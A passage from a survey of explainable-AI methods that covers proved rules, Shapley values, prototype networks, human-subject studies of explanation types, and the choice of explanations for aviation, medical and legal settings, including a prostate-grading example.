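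No version of the guarantee covers what the inputs mean. The proof shows that the vehicle brakes whenever x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, even if a plastic bag triggered the camera and a metal sign triggered the radar. A fault in the verifier could also produce a false proof. Marques-Silva lists independent checking of computed explanations as future work, with early results for only one simple type of model.

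### Irrelevant features with high Shapley scores

Abductive explanations give a strict definition of relevance, in which a feature is relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one of them. Researchers can therefore check attribution scores against a proof.

Marques-Silva does this with a small regression tree, a decision tree that outputs numbers. Its three features are x1 and x2, which can be 0 or 1, and x3, which can be 0, 1 or 2. When x1 = 1, the output is 1/2. When x1 = 0, the output is 0 unless x3 = 1, in which case it is 9/2 or 9/4, depending on x2. On the input (1,1,2), x1 alone determines the output of 1/2, so x2 and x3 are irrelevant. Yet the exact Shapley values are 0 for x1, −0.0625 for x2 and −0.25 for x3.

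The relevant feature, x1, scores 0 because its positive and negative contributions cancel out when averaged over all orders of fixing the features. The average output over all inputs is 13/16, so fixing x1 first lowers it to 1/2. If x3 is already fixed at 2, the average is 1/4, and fixing x1 raises it to 1/2.

The controller has a milder version of the problem. On (1,1,0,0), against a background of all sixteen inputs, the button's Shapley value was as far from zero as each sensor's, although the button is irrelevant to the decision. This is partly because the values were calculated for the score s, which the button does affect. If they are calculated for the decision instead, with 1 for braking and 0 for not braking, they are about 0.32 for each sensor, −0.14 for the button and 0.07 for maintenance mode. The sensors now have the largest values, but the values for the two irrelevant features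 are still not 0.

Shapley values can mislead a user who takes a score of 0 to mean that a feature made no difference. The arithmetic is still defensible, because the scores measure how each feature moves the output away from an average, and x2 and x3 do affect that average in the regression tree. The tree was built by hand, so it proves that misleading scores are possible but does not show how common they are in trained networks. Some researchers now propose calculating importance scores from abductive explanations instead.

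### Prototypes that do not guarantee the decision

Proofs also expose a gap in prototype networks, which show the user the stored cases most similar to the input. Soria and colleagues illustrate it with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first photo | Similarity, second photo |
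|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first photo scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as royal. The second scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as emperor. If the network shows only its best match, the user sees the royal beak in both cases, with the same similarity of 8.

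Soria and colleagues' remedy is the abductive latent explanation, a set of similarity scores that guarantees the decision. Its simplest version adds prototypes in order of similarity until no other class can win. Every prototype left out must have a similarity between 0 and that of the last one added. For the first photo, the royal beak alone is not enough, because the emperor features could also score up to 8. Adding the next prototype, the emperor neck patch at 3, limits the similarities of the remaining three prototypes to at most 3. Even in the worst case for royal, it then scores 95 and emperor scores 81, so the decision is certain. The second prototype is evidence for the wrong species, and it helps only by showing that none of the omitted prototypes matched better.

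For trained networks, such explanations are usually much longer than the ten prototypes a user would typically see. They contained on average about 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for cars, 78 for pets and 239 for birds. Nearly all of the usual ten-prototype displays therefore fail to guarantee the decision.

Other versions use the geometry of the hidden layer. If a patch of the image is close to one prototype, and that prototype is far from another, the patch can't be close to the second. This method needs no external verifier or radius, and it covers every image with the stated similarities. But the explanations can be very large. They averaged 671 pairs of a patch and a prototype for correctly classified birds, and included all 98,000 pairs for misclassified ones. Soria and colleagues suggest treating an unusually large explanation as a warning that the answer may be wrong, but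 concede that people can't use explanations with thousands of items.

The design of the network makes a large difference. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to other prototype networks and compared the number of prototypes needed for the bird photographs:

| Network | Accuracy | Average prototypes needed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 1.0 s |
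| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 | 0.3 s |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 0.2 s |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 2.1 s |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 1.0 s |

PIP-Net has two advantages. First, most of its prototypes have zero weight for any given class and none has a negative weight, so few prototypes can affect the result. Second, each patch's similarities to the prototypes add up to 1, so a patch that strongly matches one prototype can only weakly match the others. The geometric versions did not finish in time on the bird dataset for TesNet or the Gaussian network.

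Even 18 prototypes guarantee the decision only if the similarity scores are taken as given. A proof would therefore still hold if a score came from a wrong match, such as the one between a head prototype and a bird's stomach in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues.

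## Experiments on which explanations people understand and use best

A proof can guarantee that a rule holds for a network, but it can't guarantee that someone who reads the rule will understand the network or make better decisions. Other researchers have compared several of the ranked types of explanation on people, mostly with three measures:

- Simulatability is how well people predict the model's output. In a forward test of the controller, a participant might have to say whether the vehicle brakes on (1,0,1,0). In a counterfactual test, the question might be whether it would still brake on (1,1,0,0) if the radar lost the obstacle.
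- Decision accuracy is how often people make the right choice with the AI's help.
- Reliance is how often people follow the AI. It becomes over-reliance when they follow wrong advice.

### Rules against examples

In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared rules, at the top of the ranking, with examples, at the bottom. They asked people without diabetes to imagine that they had it and were choosing an insulin dose. A fictitious system advised a higher or lower dose than usual. One group also saw a rule that gave, for example, the temperature at which the advice would have changed. Another group also saw two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had. A third group saw only the advice.

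In the first experiment, 45 participants studied 18 situations with rules, examples or no explanations, then predicted the advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it. The rules group named the right factor significantly more often than the other two groups. The examples group did no better than the group without explanations, although that group already named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved predictions of the advice. The rules group rated their own understanding higher than the group without explanations did, but across all participants these ratings did not correlate with the ability to predict the advice.

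In the second experiment, the system was wrong a third of the time, and the 45 new participants could learn this from feedback. Both rules and examples made people follow the system's advice more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions. Some of the extra agreement was probably with wrong advice, because people would have made more correct decisions if they had only followed good advice more often.

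The rules may have failed to improve predictions because each one explained a single decision. Participants said it was hard to apply the explanations to new situations. The examples may also have needed more than 18 situations to show a pattern.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that the better explanation depends on the task. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with a question about whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Buçinca and colleagues call the list a deductive explanation, though it is less explicit than a full if-then rule.

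In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people gave their own answers, and 65 of them received the AI's advice and saw both types of explanation in turn.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by, when predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
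| Preferred by, when deciding | 37% | 63% |

People who had to make decisions preferred the ingredient list and trusted it more, but they were also more likely to accept the AI's mistakes when they saw it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people followed the advice without checking the list because checking it took more effort. In a prediction task, participants can't skip this step because they have to study the explanation to answer. Overall, explanations raised accuracy from 68% with advice alone to 74%.

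### Predicting a neural network's answers

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used two real neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted a network's outputs before and after seeing explanations, with each person's first attempt serving as a baseline. The network was wrong on half of the test inputs, so participants could not succeed by working out the true answer.

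The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor rule | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Steps to a different output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
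| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's change on census records and the prototypes' change in the counterfactual test are statistically significant. Even those are uncertain, since each has a margin of error of almost nine points, and about one of the twenty comparisons might be significant by chance. The prototype explanations also came with scores for individual features, so the examples alone may not account for the 9.5-point gain.

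One review shows how a rule can fail. The network rated "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor rule was that similar reviews containing "bittersweet" would probably be rated positive too. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule no longer applied, so it could not help people predict the network's new answer, which was negative.

Ribeiro and colleagues earlier reported better results for anchors, but they let participants skip inputs they were unsure about. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time, to avoid favouring rules that apply to very few inputs. Letting participants skip also seems reasonable, because people can see from a rule's conditions when it does not apply, and a test that makes them guess anyway does not measure that benefit.

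### Similar cases against feature scores

Examples did better than attribution in a small study of decision-making. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while judging either a person's income or their profession. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with an AI's predictions. Half the predictions came with LIME scores and half with the two most similar training cases. The AI, a random forest, was right on 62.5% of cases.

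| Task | Alone | With LIME scores | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People shown similar cases were more accurate than they or the AI had been alone. LIME scores made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

The similar cases came with the true answer as well as the AI's prediction, so participants could see when the AI had misjudged a similar person. Explanations by example don't always include the true answer. Chen and colleagues' published counts suggest that including it explains most of the difference. When the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer in 34 of 78 decisions with similar cases, against 16 of 78 with LIME scores. In 23 of the 78 decisions with similar cases, the AI had also been wrong on both cases shown, and participants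 got 20 of the 23 right. In the remaining 55, they were right only 14 times, or 25%, not much better than the 21% with LIME scores.

In experiments with images, too, examples did at least as well as the classes of explanation ranked above them. Giang Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2021 that heat maps helped people classify images no better than the nearest training photographs did. People using heat maps to tell dog breeds apart did worse than the AI alone.

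In another 2021 study, Judy Borowski and colleagues tested explanations of hidden units. Participants saw either synthetic feature visualisations or natural photographs that strongly activated a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with the visualisations and 92% with the photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Both sets of pictures were meant to convey the unit's meaning (its hidden semantics), but the photographs, which are ordinary examples, helped participants more.

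### Loans, mushrooms and wine

Larger and more recent experiments have not found a type of explanation that works best everywhere. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people accept or reject eight loan applications each. Some decided alone, and some saw only an AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy. The rest also saw similar applications, Shapley values, anchor rules or counterfactuals. None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly at the study's strict threshold. Counterfactuals, whose place in the ranking is disputed, came closest, although participants found them harder to understand than Shapley values.

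Participants in this experiment saw the AI's predictions for similar applications but not the true outcomes, so they could not see where the AI had been wrong. This may be why examples did not help here, although they had helped in the study by Chen and colleagues.

Participants who saw the AI's predictions relied on them far too much. The AI was wrong about three of the eight applications, and these participants followed the three wrong predictions 72%, 73% and 85% of the time. The 85% was for a mistake the AI made with high confidence. High confidence significantly increased reliance, so the confidence score shown next to a prediction may matter as much as the style of the explanation.

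In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) come closer to a fair test of logic rules against attribution. They trained two small neural networks, one to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and the other to tell good wine from bad. They approximated each network with a decision tree and with a weighted sum, so both explanations covered every input. They also chose the test cases so that each explanation agreed with the network on 90% of them. Rules therefore could not do better just by covering more of the network's behaviour or matching it more closely.

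The 340 participants saw trees, weights or a mixture of the two. They predicted the network's answers, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory. They then tried to change its answer by altering one feature.

For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted 78.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 65.6% for those who could see the weights. For wine, people did better with the weights, both when they worked from memory (72.3% compared with 63.9%) and when they had to change the network's answer (43.6% compared with 26.8%).

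The type of data explains part of this. The effects of the wine features mostly add up, which suits weights, while the mushroom features depend more on one another. The controller is like the mushrooms, since no weighted sum can reproduce its decisions. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, so the type of data wasn't the only difference between the two tasks.

Rules were also harder to remember. When the tree was not on the screen, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Accuracy with weights did not drop significantly. In interviews for a preliminary study, people said they tried to follow a tree from memory and got lost after recalling the wrong threshold or feature. With weights, they often only needed to remember that a high value of one feature counted for an answer and a high value of another counted against it.

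A further 300 people, almost half of those who tried, failed a simple comprehension check on the tutorial and did not take part. Even these figures may therefore overstate how well the general public would do.

### Explanations in prose

Explanations written by language models are even more explicit about the reasons for a prediction than a tree is. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) used census and student data to compare predictions alone with predictions explained in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive text. The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, but people followed the AI significantly more often with neutral text than with no explanation. Reliance appeared to decline as the text became more persuasive, perhaps because readers found the strongest version unconvincing.

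Like the handwritten rules and examples in the insulin experiment, neutral prose made people agree with the AI more but did not clearly make them better at judging when to agree.

### Rule length, expertise and effort

Rules vary so much in length that a result for one rule may not hold for another. Van der Waa and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with too many factors led people to rely too much on the system, while explanations with too few led them to rely too much on themselves. Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between trees two and three tests deep, but this is a narrow range. Neither result is much evidence about trees with dozens of tests, or about the proved rules with hundreds of pixel conditions.

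A rule can be hard to read even when it has few conditions. In 2019, Isaac Lage and colleagues found that newly defined concepts made rules harder to use than repeated variables did. The controller's rule could be shortened to "brake if there is a confirmed obstacle or a valid emergency stop", but a reader would then have to remember that "confirmed obstacle" requires both sensors and "valid emergency stop" requires maintenance mode to be off.

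Expertise also matters, and participants' backgrounds differed widely across these experiments. Most participants in Chen and colleagues' study had often used machine learning or considered themselves experts, whereas Buçinca and colleagues recruited ordinary online workers. Chen and colleagues note that their result is the opposite of that of Wang and Yin, who found that feature scores supported appropriate reliance better than examples did. According to Cau and Spano, Wang and Yin saw this advantage when people knew something about the subject. This makes sense, because people need some idea of which features should matter before they can use the scores to spot a mistake.

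Asking participants to think aloud can change an experiment's result. Buçinca and colleagues repeated their decision task with 11 people who thought aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as in the earlier prediction task. Talking through each decision probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study also thought aloud, so they may have used the similar cases more carefully than people would at work.

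Ratings are a poor substitute for these measures. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 studies with human participants and concluded that explanations generally make people feel they understand a model better, but have mixed effects on how well they actually understand it. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that highly rated explanations were more likely to lead to correct predictions.

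### What the explanation states and what the reader learns

A defender of the ranking could object that these experiments measure memory, effort and trust, while the ranking concerns the information an explanation contains. A rule still contains its conditions after a reader has forgotten it, so on this view the results are not evidence about the order of the four classes.

Some of the evidence supports this defence. In the insulin experiment, people learned the deciding factor from the rules and had trouble only when they had to go beyond it. The mushroom trees worked well as long as people could see them.

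In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues provide evidence for the other half of the argument, that attribution leaves the reader to complete the explanation. They showed 200 people graphs of artificial data over time, with highlights meant to mark the part that a simulated AI had used to choose between two classes. The highlights overlapped the correct part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's choice on 20 new graphs.

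Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted the AI's choices well, and some of those described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The highlights showed them where to look, but they had to infer the pattern themselves and did so incorrectly. Baer and colleagues did not test whether a written rule would have prevented this.

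The defence is less convincing as a reason to care about the ranking. The survey's goal is human understanding, and if having to complete an explanation themselves usually handicapped people seriously, they should do clearly worse with examples than with rules. With examples, they were worse at naming the deciding factor for an insulin dose but not at choosing the dose, and they were better at catching the AI's mistakes about food.

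The experiments do not justify reversing the ranking either. None of them compares all four classes on the same task, and hidden semantics is almost absent from them. The ingredient list was not a complete rule, the most successful examples came with true answers, and two of the studies explained random forests instead of neural networks. So the ranking is still defensible as a claim about what a careful reader could work out while looking at the explanation, but it is a poor guide to which explanation will help someone notice that the AI is wrong.

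## Choosing explanation methods for safety-critical systems

Zhang and colleagues write that interpretability "is not always needed" but is important where an error could be catastrophic. They regard logic rules as the clearest explanations, provided the rules stay simple enough to use, but they don't recommend any class of explanation for safety-critical systems in particular.

The advice follows from the ranking only if we can learn something about the network by checking the rules and everyone who helps keep the system safe needs the most explicit explanation available.

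### Checking a rule against a requirement

Engineers often write safety requirements as conditions, such as "the vehicle must brake whenever both sensors detect an obstacle". If an explanation is a logic rule, they can compare it directly with the requirement, which they can't do with a saliency map or a set of similar cases.

But the result carries over to the network only if the rule is faithful wherever the requirement applies. Suppose training had produced a faulty version of the braking controller, with

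h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − x4 − 1)

and everything else unchanged. Maintenance mode now also disables braking for obstacles, so the vehicle does not brake on (1,1,0,1) or (1,1,1,1). An engineer extracts rules from a log in which maintenance mode is always off and gets "brake if both sensors see an obstacle, or if someone has pressed the button". These rules meet the requirement and match the network on every entry in the log, but the network itself breaks the requirement.

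For any given mix of inputs,

P(network breaks the requirement) ≤ P(rules break it) + P(rules and network disagree)

If the rules never break the requirement and their fidelity is 99.9%, the network could still break it on one input in a thousand. A controller that makes one decision per second could make 3.6 such errors an hour. Aviation regulators expect a system on a large aeroplane to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Even if only one error in a million were catastrophic, the rate would be 3,600 times that limit.

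This gap disappears if the rules themselves control the vehicle, as VIPER's trees do in simple tasks, or if a verifier proves that the rules hold for the network. A verifier that can do this could usually check the requirement on the network directly, without any explanation. Proved rules are more useful for finding faults nobody thought to test for. On (1,1,0,0), the proved rule for the faulty controller has three conditions: the camera detects an obstacle, the radar detects one, and maintenance mode is off. An engineer would notice at once that the last condition should not be there.

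The second assumption can fail even when the system itself consists of rules. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and other organisations, describes this problem in expert systems, rule-based programs like MYCIN. These programs had so many rules, and chose among them in such an obscure way, that users could not follow the reasons for a decision. Restating the rules that had fired did not help enough, so developers turned to programs that answered users' questions in a dialogue.

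### Evidence for a certifier

Delseny and colleagues base the type of explanation on how much harm a failure could cause and how much the system does without a human. The people who need explanations also have different jobs.

Before deployment, a certifier has to judge how a system will behave on untested inputs. Global explanations suit this task best. For a small system, the explanation can be a complete set of rules. For a larger network, descriptions of hidden units can at least suggest what to test. Delseny and colleagues agree that a precise and correct explanation would help an authority assess a system, but they warn that nobody can guarantee to produce one and that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct are still lacking. Rules that have been proved correct fill part of this gap, but only for small networks.

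A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets three goals for explanations during development: to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, to detect bias that remains after training, and to help show that the system has no unintended behaviour. The last goal is the hardest because an explanation can reveal unintended behaviour, but establishing its absence would take a proof covering every relevant input.

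EASA mentions some explanation methods for image networks, but only as illustrations. They include pictures of what a filter responds to, saliency maps and simple approximations of the network near one input. Most of them belong to the ranking's two middle classes, attributions and hidden semantics. The filter pictures are risky for a certifier to rely on, since Geirhos and colleagues showed that a developer can manipulate them. A certifier should ask for evidence that an explanation is faithful to the network, and use an explanation without such evidence only as a source of ideas for tests.

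### Help for an operator

Operators have much less time. According to EASA, the explanation they need depends on how the human and the system share the work. The next table gives some of EASA's examples.

| Level | Example | Explanation the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | A display highlights nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing requirements |
| 1B | An assistant suggests a diversion | Enough to decide whether to accept it |
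| 2A | The system configures the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate |
| 2B | A virtual co-pilot assists a single pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | One person on the ground manages several drones | Enough to override the system |
| 3B | The aircraft flies fully autonomously | None, because there is no operator |

Engineers and accident investigators still need explanations at every level, including the last.

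When a system hands over control, the operator has to understand the situation, the reason for the handover, the problem the system could not solve and the available actions. Delseny and colleagues say that the operator does not need to understand the model's internal logic, and that trying to could be counterproductive when a fast reaction is necessary. None of the four classes of explanation helps much here, but a message such as "radar failed, brake manually" is enough.

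Someone who supervises the system and can overrule it needs more. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis has time to consider why the model preferred it to the alternatives. A driver must see instantly what the system has decided and which object it reacted to, so attribution suits the driver better than a rule. Delseny and colleagues suggest an augmented-reality display that marks the threat and the vehicle's path.

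EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision in real time in time-critical situations. It recommends telling the crew in advance about actions that affect the flight, such as lowering the landing gear. It also treats training as a form of explanation, because pilots can later use what they learned to interpret the system's behaviour.

A developer has to show that an explanation for operators is faithful, timely and relevant. EASA considers an explanation relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether a decision is appropriate. The developer can test this directly by checking whether operators make better decisions with the explanation than without it, including when the system is wrong. Several of the explanations tested on people would do poorly on this test, because they made participants follow the AI's mistakes as well as its good advice.

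### Diagnosis after an accident

Investigators can use explanation methods that are far too slow for a cockpit, such as a proof that takes three hours, because an investigation lasts for months.

Investigators first need a good record of what happened. EASA wants recordings that let them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and see when cooperation between the system and its user broke down. On an aircraft, the memory holding these recordings has to survive a crash. Investigators also need the exact version of the network, so they can rerun it and confirm it reproduces the recorded outputs before they try to explain those outputs.

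Suppose the vehicle with the original controller hit an obstacle after receiving the input (1,0,0,0). A contrastive explanation identifies two changes that would each have made it brake: a radar detection and a press of the emergency button. This directs attention to the radar, but it doesn't explain why the radar missed the obstacle or show whether the designers should have required both sensors.

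Delseny and colleagues point out that investigators also need to establish the scope of a failure, which is difficult when the behaviour comes from training. A local explanation is not enough. In eight of the controller's sixteen inputs, exactly one sensor detects an obstacle, and the complete rule shows that the vehicle fails to brake on six of those eight. For a large network, investigators would have to estimate the scope by running many variations of the recorded inputs. They would then have to test any repair on those variations, since a repair can fix the recorded case but not similar ones.

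### Faults in the training data

Explanation by example ranks last in explanatory power, but it is the most useful class for tracing a fault to the training data. Attribution may give the first sign of a fault. In a well-known case that Delseny and colleagues mention, a classifier learned to associate snow in the background with wolves rather than huskies. An attribution heat map can reveal this kind of mistake.

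Influence estimates are unreliable for deep networks, so engineers should correct or remove the suspect records, retrain the network and check that the fault has gone. Even perfect estimates couldn't trace a fault to missing data, such as when the controller ignores the emergency button because its training data has no examples of anyone pressing it.

Finding missing cases requires comparing the training data with the conditions in which the system will operate. Delseny and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee in advance that a set of images is representative, although software can detect some new images that differ from it. Restricting the task helps, as in their example of nearly 90,000 mammograms taken by a controlled procedure. These images all show the same part of the body and vary mainly with factors such as the patient's age and the presence of cancer.

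### Legal requirements in December 2026

The published requirements for aviation, medical devices and high-risk AI leave the choice of explanation largely to the developer.

In its 2024 concept paper, which is guidance, EASA expects developers to ensure that explanations are valid but doesn't suggest how to demonstrate this. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article that quotes the agency, a second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation rules. In a new draft of the concept paper, published in June 2026, EASA (2026) extended the guidance to advanced automation and to further techniques, including symbolic AI. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposals and wrote that the level of explanation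 should be "fit for the safety and operational context", which doesn't rule out any of the four classes of explanation.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately (Article 13). The people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and override it (Article 14). Neither article specifies a type of explanation, and neither applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in July as Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act mostly does not apply directly to aircraft, but future aviation rules on AI safety components must take these requirements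 into account.

Innani, You and colleagues (2026) report in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor the European CE-marking system specifies what counts as sufficient evidence of explainability. This leaves developers unsure what to provide and reviewers unsure what to request. Innani and colleagues propose matching the evidence to the risk. Pictures might be enough for software that only sorts slides before a pathologist sees them, while high-risk uses would need several explanation methods and tests at different hospitals.

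Data protection law comes closest to favouring a type of explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that providing a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how different data would have changed the result, might be sufficient. The court did not require this form, however, and the right concerns decisions about individuals, so it has little bearing on systems such as automatic brakes.

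### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop ProtoPNet, argued in a 2019 article that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace the black box. Any less accurate explanation is wrong about some decisions, and the user can't tell which ones. Delseny and colleagues similarly note that a sufficiently complete causal model of a network could replace the network.

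Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. When the data consist of meaningful features in a table, different kinds of model often perform about equally well. For example, on data from Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Her theoretical argument is that if a large and varied set of models fits the data almost equally well, the set is likely to include a simple one.

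Photographs are harder, because no short rule about pixels can recognise a pedestrian. For these, Rudin recommends networks interpretable by design, such as ProtoPNet. But these networks can lose some accuracy, and their users still need an explanation of why the network scores two patches as similar.

A simple model doesn't guarantee good human supervision. In experiments published by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in 2021, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

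Other critics accept that explanations added afterwards are unreliable but don't conclude that developers should abandon black boxes. Innani and colleagues cite Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that current explanation methods often give false hope at the level of a single patient. They also cite a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. The panel treated performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, and explainability as recommended but not mandatory. On this view, good results in clinical trials can justify using a tool even if nobody can explain every prediction. Innani and colleagues themselves hold that explainability is not always required but contributes strongly to trust, especially for new tools and high-stakes decisions.

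Rudin is clearly right about the braking controller, because it has four meaningful inputs and a one-sentence rule could do its job exactly. Her argument is much harder to apply to the network that classifies the camera's picture as "obstacle" or "no obstacle". Many real systems combine both kinds of task, and developers can use rules for one part even if they have none for the other.

### A prostate biopsy

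Prostate cancer grading is an example of such a combination. Pathologists assign each area of the tumour a pattern number, which rises as the glands look less normal. If a biopsy contains two patterns, they write the number of the more common one first and add the other. A grade of 3 + 4 is less serious than 4 + 3, although both add up to 7.

A hospital might use a network to outline the patterns on a scanned slide and an explicit rule to turn their areas into a grade. If the network labels 55% of the tumour as pattern 3 and 45% as pattern 4, the grade is 3 + 4, and anyone can check this step. But if the network has labelled a tenth of the tumour as pattern 3 when it is pattern 4, the true shares are 45% and 55%. The correct grade is then 4 + 3, and the patient may need more aggressive treatment. The rule is a perfectly faithful explanation of how the areas became a grade, but the error occurred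 earlier, when the network outlined the patterns.

The hospital therefore has to examine how the network analyses the tissue. Innani and colleagues organise explanation methods for pathology around clinical questions, and none of their five families of methods uses logic rules.

A heat map is a quick first check of whether the network focuses on the tumour or on something irrelevant, such as a pen mark or a fold in the tissue. To test whether the highlighted region affects the answer, the hospital can cover it and run the network again. The cover should resemble real tissue, such as a blurred copy or a patch of neighbouring tissue, because a black square would be unlike anything in the network's training data. Suppose the score for pattern 4 falls from 0.90 to 0.40 when the hospital covers the highlighted region, but only to 0.88 when it covers an equally large region elsewhere. This is good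 evidence that the network relies on the highlighted region.

The region also has to make medical sense. Pathologists associate pattern 4 with cribriform glands, which have holes like a sieve. The hospital can use TCAV to test whether the network's answer is sensitive to this concept, and compare the regions the network associates with the concept against outlines drawn by several experts. Innani and colleagues test whether a highlighted region makes medical sense separately from whether it affects the grade, because a region can pass one test and fail the other. For example, covering the edge of the slide might change the grade even though the edge has no medical meaning.

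Similar training cases help to identify slides that a pathologist should look at again. If the closest cases have conflicting grades, the network has probably not learned a clear distinction there. For slides unlike anything in the training data, Innani and colleagues recommend a trust score, which Heinrich Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018. In simplified form, it is

trust score = distance to the nearest case with another label / distance to the nearest case with the predicted label

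The distances are between the network's hidden values. A score of 2 can come from distances of 2 and 1 or 20 and 10. In the second case the slide may be far from all the training data, so the hospital should look at the distances as well as their ratio.

The more accurate methods can take hours per slide, so it would make sense to run them on a varied sample before deployment and on disputed cases afterwards, and to use faster ones in daily work. The sample should include slides from other hospitals, because scanners and tissue stains differ. According to Innani and colleagues, few studies in the field jointly test whether highlighted regions affect the prediction, whether the concepts are medically valid and whether the explanations remain reliable at other sites. A pathologist who disagrees with the grade should be able to override it and record why, which also gives the developer cases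 to investigate.

### Testing, verification and monitoring

Even if every explanation in the biopsy example were correct, the hospital wouldn't know how often the network assigns the wrong grade. Only tests on slides with reliable grades can establish that. If a system handles n independent and representative test cases without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. If the network graded 3,000 such slides without a serious error, the hospital could be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below about one in a thousand.

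Testing also has limits, because supporting a rate below one failure in a billion hours for an aircraft system would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Formal verification can cover every input within a defined range, including ones that no test would reach, and it works whether or not anyone understands the network. However, it is too slow for most large networks, and someone has to state the requirement precisely. "Brake if both sensors detect an obstacle" is easy to write as a formula, but "brake if there is a pedestrian in the picture" is not, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

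After deployment, conditions may change in ways that neither the tests nor the proofs covered. EASA wants systems to check continuously that their inputs stay within the range and distribution they were designed for, that their outputs stay within the expected limits and that their confidence is high enough. Operators should have procedures for responding to warnings. A heat map cannot replace these checks, because it can look normal even when a slide comes from a scanner new to the network.

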